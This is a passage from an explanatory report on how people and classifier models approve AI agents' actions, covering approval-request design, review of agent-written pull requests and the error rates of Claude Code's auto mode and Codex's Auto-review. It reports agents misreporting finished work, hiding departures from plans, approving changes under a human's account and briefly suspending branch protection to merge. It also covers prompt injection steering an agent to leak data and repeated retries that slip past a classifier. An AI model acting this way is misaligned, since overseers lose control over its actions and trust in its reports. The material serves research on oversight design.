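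To test directly whether reviewers lose skill, researchers would have to follow them for months and measure how many dangerous requests they catch when rested. Anthropic's experiment covers single sessions, and the app-store experiment covers three weeks of a much simpler task. A decline in performance in either experiment could come from habituation, with no loss of skill. Habituation and skill loss would need different remedies, because a break can restore attention, but a reviewer who has forgotten how the database works needs practice.

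The argument ends with a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions and judge agents by signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries. Reviewers would then have even less information for judging the agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim that anyone has observed the whole loop. The loop would also require training to treat approvals as a sign of success. A developer could avoid that by independently checking a sample of approvals.

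A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the work proceeds. This difference is one reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The practitioners' accounts suggest a further problem with the objection, because a third of the respondents had adapted by becoming less careful. This can feel like a success to someone whose agent has never done any damage, because the work goes faster.

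## What an approval request shows the reviewer

Even a rested, attentive reviewer can approve a dangerous action if the request leaves out information needed for the decision. Most requests show little. Wang and colleagues compared the displays in production systems and found that some, such as the agent Manus's default prompt, contain only a question about whether to allow the action. The most common kind shows the raw command on one line. More detailed displays, such as a preview of the lines an edit will change, mostly accompany file edits and whole plans, not commands.

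An approval request can fail to inform the reviewer in three ways. The command may not reveal its effect, the description may come from the agent rather than a trusted record, or the danger may lie in earlier steps that the reviewer can't see.

### Commands that hide their effects

Approving the command "python3 setup.py" lets the setup.py script do anything the user's account can do, though many programmers would recognise the command as a routine way to install a project. In their study of file damage, Zhong and colleagues use this command to illustrate uninformative prompts. A careful reviewer could read the script first, but it may load code from other projects, which may load more.

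A readable command can also be unclear because its effect depends on the state of the system, as with the pattern that matches old branches. Many tools have a "dry run" option that reports what a command would do without doing it. For programs that can't predict their own effects, the mediator can run the command on a copy and show the user the changes, as YoloFS does. Neither method helps much with a script that sends data to an outside server, because the harm is done once the data has left.

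Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe, such as outputs and file changes, and are much less sure what happens out of view. They recommend that permission systems make an action's consequences clearer, including whether the user could reverse it.

### Descriptions written by the agent

An agent can explain an obscure command in plain language, and AWS advises showing the agent's reasoning to the reviewer. But the agent may misunderstand its own command, or planted instructions may have shaped the explanation. In either case, the reviewer may approve a description that doesn't match the command the mediator runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of attacks when trusted software wrote the request from the actual call, and 30% when the agent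 described it.

Agents' reports on finished work give some idea of how far to trust their descriptions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their tool-call logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and a message listing them all would be as long as the log.

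False claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but not run them. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only read existing material. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. These were claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher. An agent may also describe one pending command more accurately than an hour of completed work.

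People sometimes believe the agent even when better evidence is on the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent. When one person had it order food, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The person accepted this, although the browser showed only two.

### Danger in earlier steps

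Even an accurate description of the next action can be too narrow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

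Suppose an agent requests approval to send a file to an auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request does not show that the file contains data the user said must not be sent out. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is permitted on its own completes a workflow the user has forbidden. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone.

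The reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file. Binding the approval to the exact file and recipient doesn't help here, because the agent sends exactly what the reviewer approved. Mitchell and colleagues point out that approvers have to keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces aren't designed to help them do this. Someone on a shared queue may never have seen the earlier actions.

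### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much of this a better request can fix. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from scenarios about email, cloud documents and purchasing. Two thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative violations.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. A second interface added the exact arguments of the tool call. A third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier event in time order. The last, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them according to four principles:

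- Quote the user's restriction word for word.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient from a trusted record, not from the agent's paraphrase.
- State the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps.
- Link that statement to the events that support it, and show any missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The ledger doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer compares the statement with "summary totals only" and decides whether to approve.

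| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points between the plain prompt and the ledger, and nearly three quarters of that drop came from adding information. The rest, from 32.5% with the log to 24.2% with the ledger, came from organising the same information better. This smaller effect is statistically uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. An interval of that width around the full 31-point drop would still exclude zero, so the evidence for showing reviewers more information is much stronger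 than the evidence for this particular layout.

The third interface added both the history and the restriction, so the study can't separate their effects. This matters for designers because recording where every file came from takes more work than quoting one sentence from the user.

Reviewers approved slightly fewer harmless requests with each step, from 110 of 120 down to 103, so some of the improvement may come from reviewers becoming more suspicious of everything. General suspicion can't explain most of the improvement, because reviewers refused 37 more unsafe requests but only 7 more harmless ones.

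When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger was no better than the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may compress these cases too much and that a diagram of the steps might work better. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert. All four interfaces would probably do worse in an ordinary queue, where unsafe requests are rare.

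The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In practice, software has to work out the consequence from its own records. The researchers' monitor gives each new file the history of everything the agent read to create it. This is deliberately cautious, but it doesn't resolve the invoice case, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor has to distinguish adding up the rows from copying them.

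In a separate test, it detected 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. When it received only part of the record of the agent's actions, it detected 64% of cumulative violations.

A reviewer who trusts the summary may be misled when the monitor misses something. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar effect with an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Hossain and colleagues recommend a follow-up study to test whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries.

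### Better requests take longer to read

The ledger takes about twice as long to read as the plain prompt. Volunteers also found it harder work, with an average workload score of 43.0 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the plain prompt. At the median speeds, a reviewer who never paused could decide about 221 plain prompts an hour, 154 requests with exact arguments, 108 with the ledger, or 93 with the full log.

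Suppose a queue receives 200 requests an hour, of which 4 are dangerous, and reviewers perform as they did in the study. The hourly averages would be:

| Arrangement | Requests read | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one reviewer | 200 | 2.2 | 16 |
| Ledger, one reviewer, unread requests run | 108 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Ledger, one reviewer, unread requests refused | 108 | 0.5 | 105 |
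| Ledger, two reviewers | 200 | 1.0 | 28 |

With one reviewer and a queue that fails open, switching to the better request makes the result slightly worse. The reviewer catches a larger share of the dangerous requests they read, but 92 requests an hour now run unread. Below about 180 requests an hour, the ledger gives a better result even if unread requests run. Above that, the company has to pay for a second reviewer, refuse many harmless actions or send fewer requests for review. These figures leave out fatigue and how rare dangerous requests are, so they illustrate the tradeoff between reading time and catch rate but don't estimate how many dangerous actions a real queue would miss.

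The monitor can reduce the number of requests by blocking actions it recognises as violations. Hossain and colleagues tested this on two agents without a human reviewer. Without the monitor, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. When the monitor blocked both violations and cases it couldn't judge, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person instead and stating what evidence is missing. However, the monitor needs complete records. With partial records, blocking every uncertain case cut completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

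Current products rarely offer such a division of labour. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

### Approving a plan

A reviewer can also approve a plan instead of each step. One careful decision then covers dozens of actions, and users seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of them. A plan also lets the user reject an entire approach, and Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish that from refusing one action. In Claude Code, the user can send the agent back to keep planning or edit the plan directly.

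For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers put a lot of effort into plans because correcting a design is easier than correcting finished code. They also broke work into small pieces they could test separately. But they found it hard to judge how much detail a plan needed. Agents overlooked constraints that seemed too obvious to write down, and one developer complained that an agent would forget an important technical decision within hours and make a different one.

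A plan can leave out a dangerous detail, and reviewers may check it less closely if it sounds reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising an agent's finished work with 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart, which focused on the overall process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

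Approving a plan can also reduce supervision of the rest of the session. In Claude Code, the first option in the plan approval prompt usually starts auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option instead turns off further prompts for the session. The keyboard shortcut that normally switches modes approves the plan at this prompt. A user who agrees with the plan may not have considered whether the agent should carry it out without further approval.

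### When the agent departs from the plan

Approving a plan can replace reviewing each step only if the agent does what the plan describes. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study assumed it would. One said of the agent's work after planning, "I don't care what it does in between."

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated plan steps. The estimate is rough. About a fifth of the steps they extracted with a language model weren't in the agent's text, which could inflate the figure. They also compared only broad types of action, which could lower it. An agent that planned to run the tests but ran a search command instead would count as having followed the plan, because both are commands.

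*From Plan to Action* (2026) reports similar behaviour when the plan comes from the agent's instructions. Depending on the model, agents skipped phases, changed their order or took actions outside the plan. One likely reason is that the plan becomes less prominent as the history of tool calls, file contents and error messages grows.

An agent should sometimes depart from its plan, for example when it discovers that a file is missing. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, how far an agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code. That is reassuring about the quality of the code, but it doesn't show that the user would have approved the extra actions.

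The final report may also hide a departure from the plan. When agents followed their plans, their reports matched what they had done, but the further they departed, the more their reports resembled the original plan. A user who checks the report against the approved plan may therefore find that the two match when the agent did something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan, the report and the log together, and marking planned steps that never happened and unplanned actions that did.

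Those marks help after the work is finished, but they can't stop an unplanned deletion. To prevent one, someone has to turn the approved plan into limits that the mediator enforces. Drift's failure against malicious tools showed that comparing tool calls with the plan's text is not enough. For a plan to clean up branches, a temporary rule could let the agent delete five named local branches and hold any other deletion for approval. If the agent then found a sixth branch to delete, the reviewer would judge only that addition, which takes less time than rereading the whole plan.

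## Code review under a high volume of agent-written changes

Software teams reviewed proposed changes before approving them long before agents wrote any. Code review is the best-documented approval queue that handles automated submissions, because public projects keep their reviews online, where researchers can count them.

### Pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's shared code. The author prepares it on a separate branch, and a hosting site such as GitHub shows reviewers which lines would differ. The site adds the change to the main branch only when someone with merge rights accepts it, and outside contributors, whether human or agent, lack those rights. A team can also restrict its own members with branch protection, a setting that blocks a merge until, for example, someone other than the author has approved it and the automated tests have passed.

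Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, a code reviewer sees the finished work and can spend hours on it. The team can usually reverse a bad merge, but some teams deploy merged code automatically, so customers may already be running it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026.

### Merges with no recorded review

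Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined 26,999 merged pull requests from public projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. They called a merge silent if no person other than the author had commented on or reviewed the change. Among agent-written changes, 79.27% of those in the AIDev collection and 49.01% of those in the MOSAIC-3M collection merged silently. The paper appeared in October 2026, but all the pull requests were opened in June and July 2025.

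OpenAI's Codex explains most of the higher figure. It wrote 16,935 of the 21,855 changes in AIDev and accounts for 90.2% of the silent merges, which implies a silent rate of about 92% for Codex and roughly 35% for the other agents together. Some silently merged changes may still have been reviewed. Treude and Baltes point out that a developer who reviews a change in a conversation with the agent leaves no comment on the pull request, so researchers will count the change as unreviewed.

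A narrower comparison avoids part of this problem. In MOSAIC-3M, 2,232 pull requests came from outsiders with no right to merge, so somebody else must have accepted each one. Outside reviewers left a review on 82.7% of the human-written changes and 63.6% of the agent-written ones. The gap was about as large after adjusting for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity. But Soualhi and Suleiman didn't adjust for the purpose of the change, and some of the gap could arise because agents and people submit different kinds of work.

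A recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. About 71% of the agent-written ones had a review, a slightly higher share than for the human-written ones. Agents alone did 58% of those reviews, so about 30% of all the agent-written changes had any recorded human review.

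### More reviews, but perhaps lighter ones

Projects seem to have become more careful with agent-written changes since summer 2025. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull requests of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, while the rate for human-written changes stayed near 14%. The 79.27% figure comes from the start of this decline, so it is a poor guide to current practice.

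Agarwal and colleagues counted a comment from the developer who had run the agent as human review. In an average project, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes were examined only by their author. If researchers treat the agent as the author, its operator is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. If they treat the agent as a tool, independent review has sharply declined, because the operator has reviewed their own work.

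The share of agent-written changes merged without review varied by type. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes were unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects decide which agent changes to review based on how risky they seem. That fits the figures better than indiscriminate skipping, which would give similar rates for every type.

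Reviewers can misjudge risk, though. A bad change to a test can disable a check that later changes rely on. Soualhi and Suleiman did not find that reviewers were consistently more cautious when agents changed test or deployment settings along with the application. In matched pairs from AIDev, silent merges were slightly less common for these changes (43.1%) than for the changes they were compared with (47.2%). In 80 pairs from MOSAIC-3M, they were more common (56.2% against 42.5%), though that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

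Some types of change are riskier than others. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined code that sets up servers, networks and permissions. Of the agent changes that extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened someone's permissions. About a quarter of the agents' migrations and removals could have destroyed stored data. Simple modifications showed few signs of risk.

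Wider coverage says little about how closely anyone reads. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, 11,429 reviews in all. They compared each person's earlier reviews with the later ones:

- Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Most of the other reviews were comments that neither approved the change nor asked for revisions.
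- Between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.
- The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so these projects hadn't become more lenient toward all changes. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. But they didn't measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Agarwal and colleagues describe their result as the opposite, yet both results could be right, because more changes may get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

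### Who approved the changes at Bashi AI

Public records show which account approved a change, but not who was operating the account. For *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) could also consult saved transcripts of the agent sessions. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents. The company was preparing for an audit and wanted its records to show that a second person had approved every change. Manji and two engineers merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji estimates that agents had a part in at least 657 of them.

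Manji's agents worked through Manji's own GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge changes and alter branch protection. Until late September, administrators could merge without approval. Excluding routine updates by a bot, only 103 of the 391 merges in that period had both an approval from another account and a passing test on the exact version merged. The company then tightened the rule, but agents could still suspend it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

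From 3 October, the rule applied to every account, and all 263 merges into the main branch met it. For 71 of them (27%), however, an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. From 28 September, when the team began working under the rule, that account approved 86 pull requests from the engineers, and agent sessions submitted all of those approvals. Most came from a script that approved a change once an agent had reviewed it and its tests had passed.

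Manji had personally decided some of these approvals and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which, so nobody can establish who decided each of the 71 merges. A person may have read some of the changes carefully. In 57 of the merges, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped build it. An agent had submitted the approval too, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work. Amazon's peer-review rule would have the same weakness if a peer's agent could approve under the peer's name.

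For the other 192 merges, Manji had only the engineers' accounts and no transcripts from their machines. One engineer said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer checked the findings before posting anything. This is still human review, but someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

On 16 October the same engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", which was to fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. Manji's account then merged both changes without the fix, and the engineer later submitted the fix separately for one of them. GitHub doesn't enforce conditions written in an approval, so a reviewer who wants a condition met has to request changes and withhold approval until the author has made them.

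The rule also covered only the main and production branches. On 14 October an agent merged seven stacked pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. For six of them, the required test had not started on the version the agent merged. An engineer approved the combined change before it entered the main branch, so the agent broke no rule. However, the history attributes the seven merges to the technical lead.

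The evidence comes from one small company with two weeks of full enforcement, and Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers and chose which incidents to report. The finding about identity doesn't depend on the company's size, though, because any agent that uses a person's login leaves the same record. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from people on a list, but the agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study period ended.

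### Queues that anyone can fill

An open-source project, like a patent office, can't choose how many people send it work. AI-written reports have overloaded some projects, which shows what happens to a small group of reviewers when submissions take little effort to produce. These cases differ from an approval queue for agents because the reports come from outsiders rather than the reviewer's own agent, and accepting one doesn't execute anything.

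The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes the project's queue for security reports. Seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week, and each took hours to several days to assess. By the end of its reward program, the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 real flaws.

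In earlier years, more than 15% of reports to curl's bug bounty described a real vulnerability. The share fell below 5% during 2025 as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In January 2026, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours, and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month to remove the incentive for careless reports.

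The false reports largely disappeared by the spring, but the queue kept growing. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported in April that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Almost all showed signs of AI use. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg credited better tools for the improvement, so ending the rewards may have had little to do with it. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 noted that 18 reports had arrived on one day in May, as many as in two months two years earlier.

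Accurate vulnerability reports are in some ways harder on reviewers than false ones. Stenberg told a conference in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that they take longer to assess and rarely come with a fix. When fewer than one report in twenty was real, a maintainer who ignored them all lost little, but Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring AI-assisted reports now would leave users exposed to real flaws.

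The curl project has restricted its queue several times. From 1 July to 3 August it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with a paid support contract, according to Root.cz's *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách*. For a week in October it received about ten reports a day, some twenty times the rate of a year earlier. From 26 October it required reports of low or medium severity to be filed in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that more than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity.

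Publishing a flaw before the fix is ready also informs attackers. But Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, told Elektroniktidningen that secrecy achieves little when anyone with a widely available tool can find the same flaw the next day.

When Stenberg asked on social media, maintainers of more than 20 projects besides curl, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and git, reported similar floods. The list includes only people who saw the question and chose to answer, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

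In January, Stenberg did not yet see pull requests as a source of overload for curl, because automated tests could reject poor changes before anyone spent time on them. By October, AI-assisted pull requests were rising steeply, and some contributors didn't seem to understand what their agents had written. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October.

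Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents on how practitioners are responding to agent-written changes and found that restriction was the response projects had most often adopted. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. The browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval.

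*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. They cared less about banning AI than about whether a change was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. These conditions return some of the work to the contributor. Closing the queue saves reviewers more time, but newcomers lose a way to show what they can do.

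### Should human code review end?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that teams should stop requiring people to review routine changes. Human reviewers often miss deep logic errors, and agent-written code makes this worse because it looks plausible. Reviewers also can't keep up with agents, so compulsory review becomes a bottleneck and then a formality. Monperrus claims that agents can look for defects, enforce standards and explain changes more cheaply. The paper therefore recommends that a separate agent review most agent-written code, and that people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

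The argument about scale is strong. Manji cites an Anthropic report of more than 30,000 merged changes a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take 2,500 hours, or the working day of over 300 people. Since September 2026, GitHub's review agent has also been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

The claim that agents review as well as people has less support. Monperrus offers no new experiment and relies partly on tests in which agents repair faults that someone has already reported, which is easier than noticing a fault nobody has mentioned. Monperrus also concedes that an agent may silently approve a defect and that models from the same family may share blind spots, and suggests requiring agreement among several different models and training reviewing agents to say when they are unsure.

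One reply, from Treude and Baltes, is that a pull request does more than get code reviewed. It also groups changes for testing, records the reasons for them and who is responsible, and lets outsiders contribute. None of the replacements they examined did all of this. But this is mainly an objection to abolishing pull requests, and a team could keep them and let an agent approve them. The point about responsibility does apply to Monperrus's proposal, since someone must still answer for a change that only agents have read.

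Another reply applies the worry about lost skill to a whole team. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog posts and online discussions. Many practitioners in these sources warned that a team that stops reading its changes becomes less able to repair its software or review it well, which Agarwal and colleagues present as a claim for others to test. If the practitioners are right, such a team would also be worse at judging the high-risk changes that Monperrus would leave to people.

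The dispute is about how many harmful changes human reviewers catch that a separate reviewing agent would miss. The merge datasets can't answer this because they record comments and approvals, not defects, but Manji's two engineers offered some evidence. Both said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them, and added little when they only read that code. One of them thought to repeat an agent's test, which an agent could also have done, and saw it fail three times out of five although the automated check had passed.

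## Using a model as the approver

The reviewing agents that Monperrus favours judge finished changes. A model can also take the reviewer's place while an agent is still working and decide on each held action within seconds. The two best-documented products that do this are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, released in March 2026, and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, released in April 2026. In both, a second model answers most of the requests that would otherwise interrupt the user.

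### Auto mode's three tiers

As Anthropic described the design in March, auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow allow rules.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
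- A model called the classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, which would otherwise let commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

The classifier's written instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage, switching off logs, searching for passwords and deploying to production. Organisations can add rules and name the servers they trust. The classifier also has to decide what the user has authorised. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion in the "clean up old branches" case, because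 the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

To save time, the classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same text before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. The second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had caught, so the miss rate on real cases of overreach rose from 6.6% to 17%.

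A queue with human reviewers could hardly use the first stage alone. At the company with 100 agents making 2,000 calls an hour, the first stage would raise about 170 false alarms an hour, but the three reviewers can decide only 120 requests an hour. Using both stages would reduce the false alarms to about 8 an hour.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, because a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, which may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those outputs and warns the agent if they look like an attack.

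Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. With the agent's prose and the tool results added, it did worse on overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Removing tool results leaves the classifier unable to check many facts. If an agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. By August, Anthropic had started to supply some of the missing facts, which helps the classifier without exposing it to the agent's arguments. Anthropic now gives it the state of the repository before a git command that could discard uncommitted work, and tells it whether the destination is public before a push.

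When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before it returns its results.

### After a refusal

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If the run is unattended, it ends instead. If the classifier fails to give a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

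When the agent can continue after a refusal, a false alarm usually means just one more attempt. But a determined or confused agent also gets more attempts at a dangerous action. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each verdict were independent, an agent that tried the same deletion in three different ways would get at least one through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to give similar commands the same verdict and agents often change course after a refusal. The limit of three refusals in a row is meant for agents that keep trying.

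### Auto-review and its 10,000 actions

Codex can normally read files, edit the project and run local commands inside its sandbox without approval. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as reach a blocked website or change a file elsewhere. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers these approval requests.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

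| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused by the reviewer | 7 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In manual mode, a person would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. The example shows how much interruption Auto-review removes, but not how safe the result was, because nobody reviewed the 9,280 actions in the sandbox and there is no record of how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The proportions also depend on how much of its ordinary work a team puts inside the sandbox. Putting more there leaves fewer actions to review, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends doing that before making the reviewer more lenient.

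OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and the tool results, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally run read-only checks. This extra information might show who owns job abc123. But it can also include the agent's excuses and text planted by an attacker. Anthropic found that such material made its classifier worse, but OpenAI's reviewer is a different model with different instructions, so the finding may not apply to it.

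Codex interrupts the agent if the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50, while the agent is working on one user message. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's decision into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. Auto mode similarly doesn't let users override blocks on sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

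### What the error rates measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published test results for their reviewers:

| System and date | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Refused 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | Caught 83% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Caught 94.3% |
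| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command | Caught 89% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | Caught 90.3% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | Caught 99.3% |

Auto-review's 90.3% and auto mode's 83% don't show which is better, because the tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. OpenAI generated its cases because dangerous actions were too rare in its own traffic. Generated cases may be easier or harder than real ones, depending on how they are written. Anthropic's sample is also small. Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 cases, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also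 leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind to catch.

Auto mode's rise from 83% to 89% isn't evidence of improvement either. The August commands were the ones Anthropic showed to paid testers, and it chose them to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only twenty, the 116 misses could come from two or three of them.

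The false alarm rates are also shares of different totals. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the actions that had already reached the edge of the sandbox, and the rate across all actions is 0.07%. OpenAI also counted an approval as correct if a user had approved the same request. Some users approve without reading, so the reviewer could score well by repeating their mistakes.

OpenAI's catch rate for injections depends on which attacks are counted. It was 99.3% for running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data, but fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the added misses were too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

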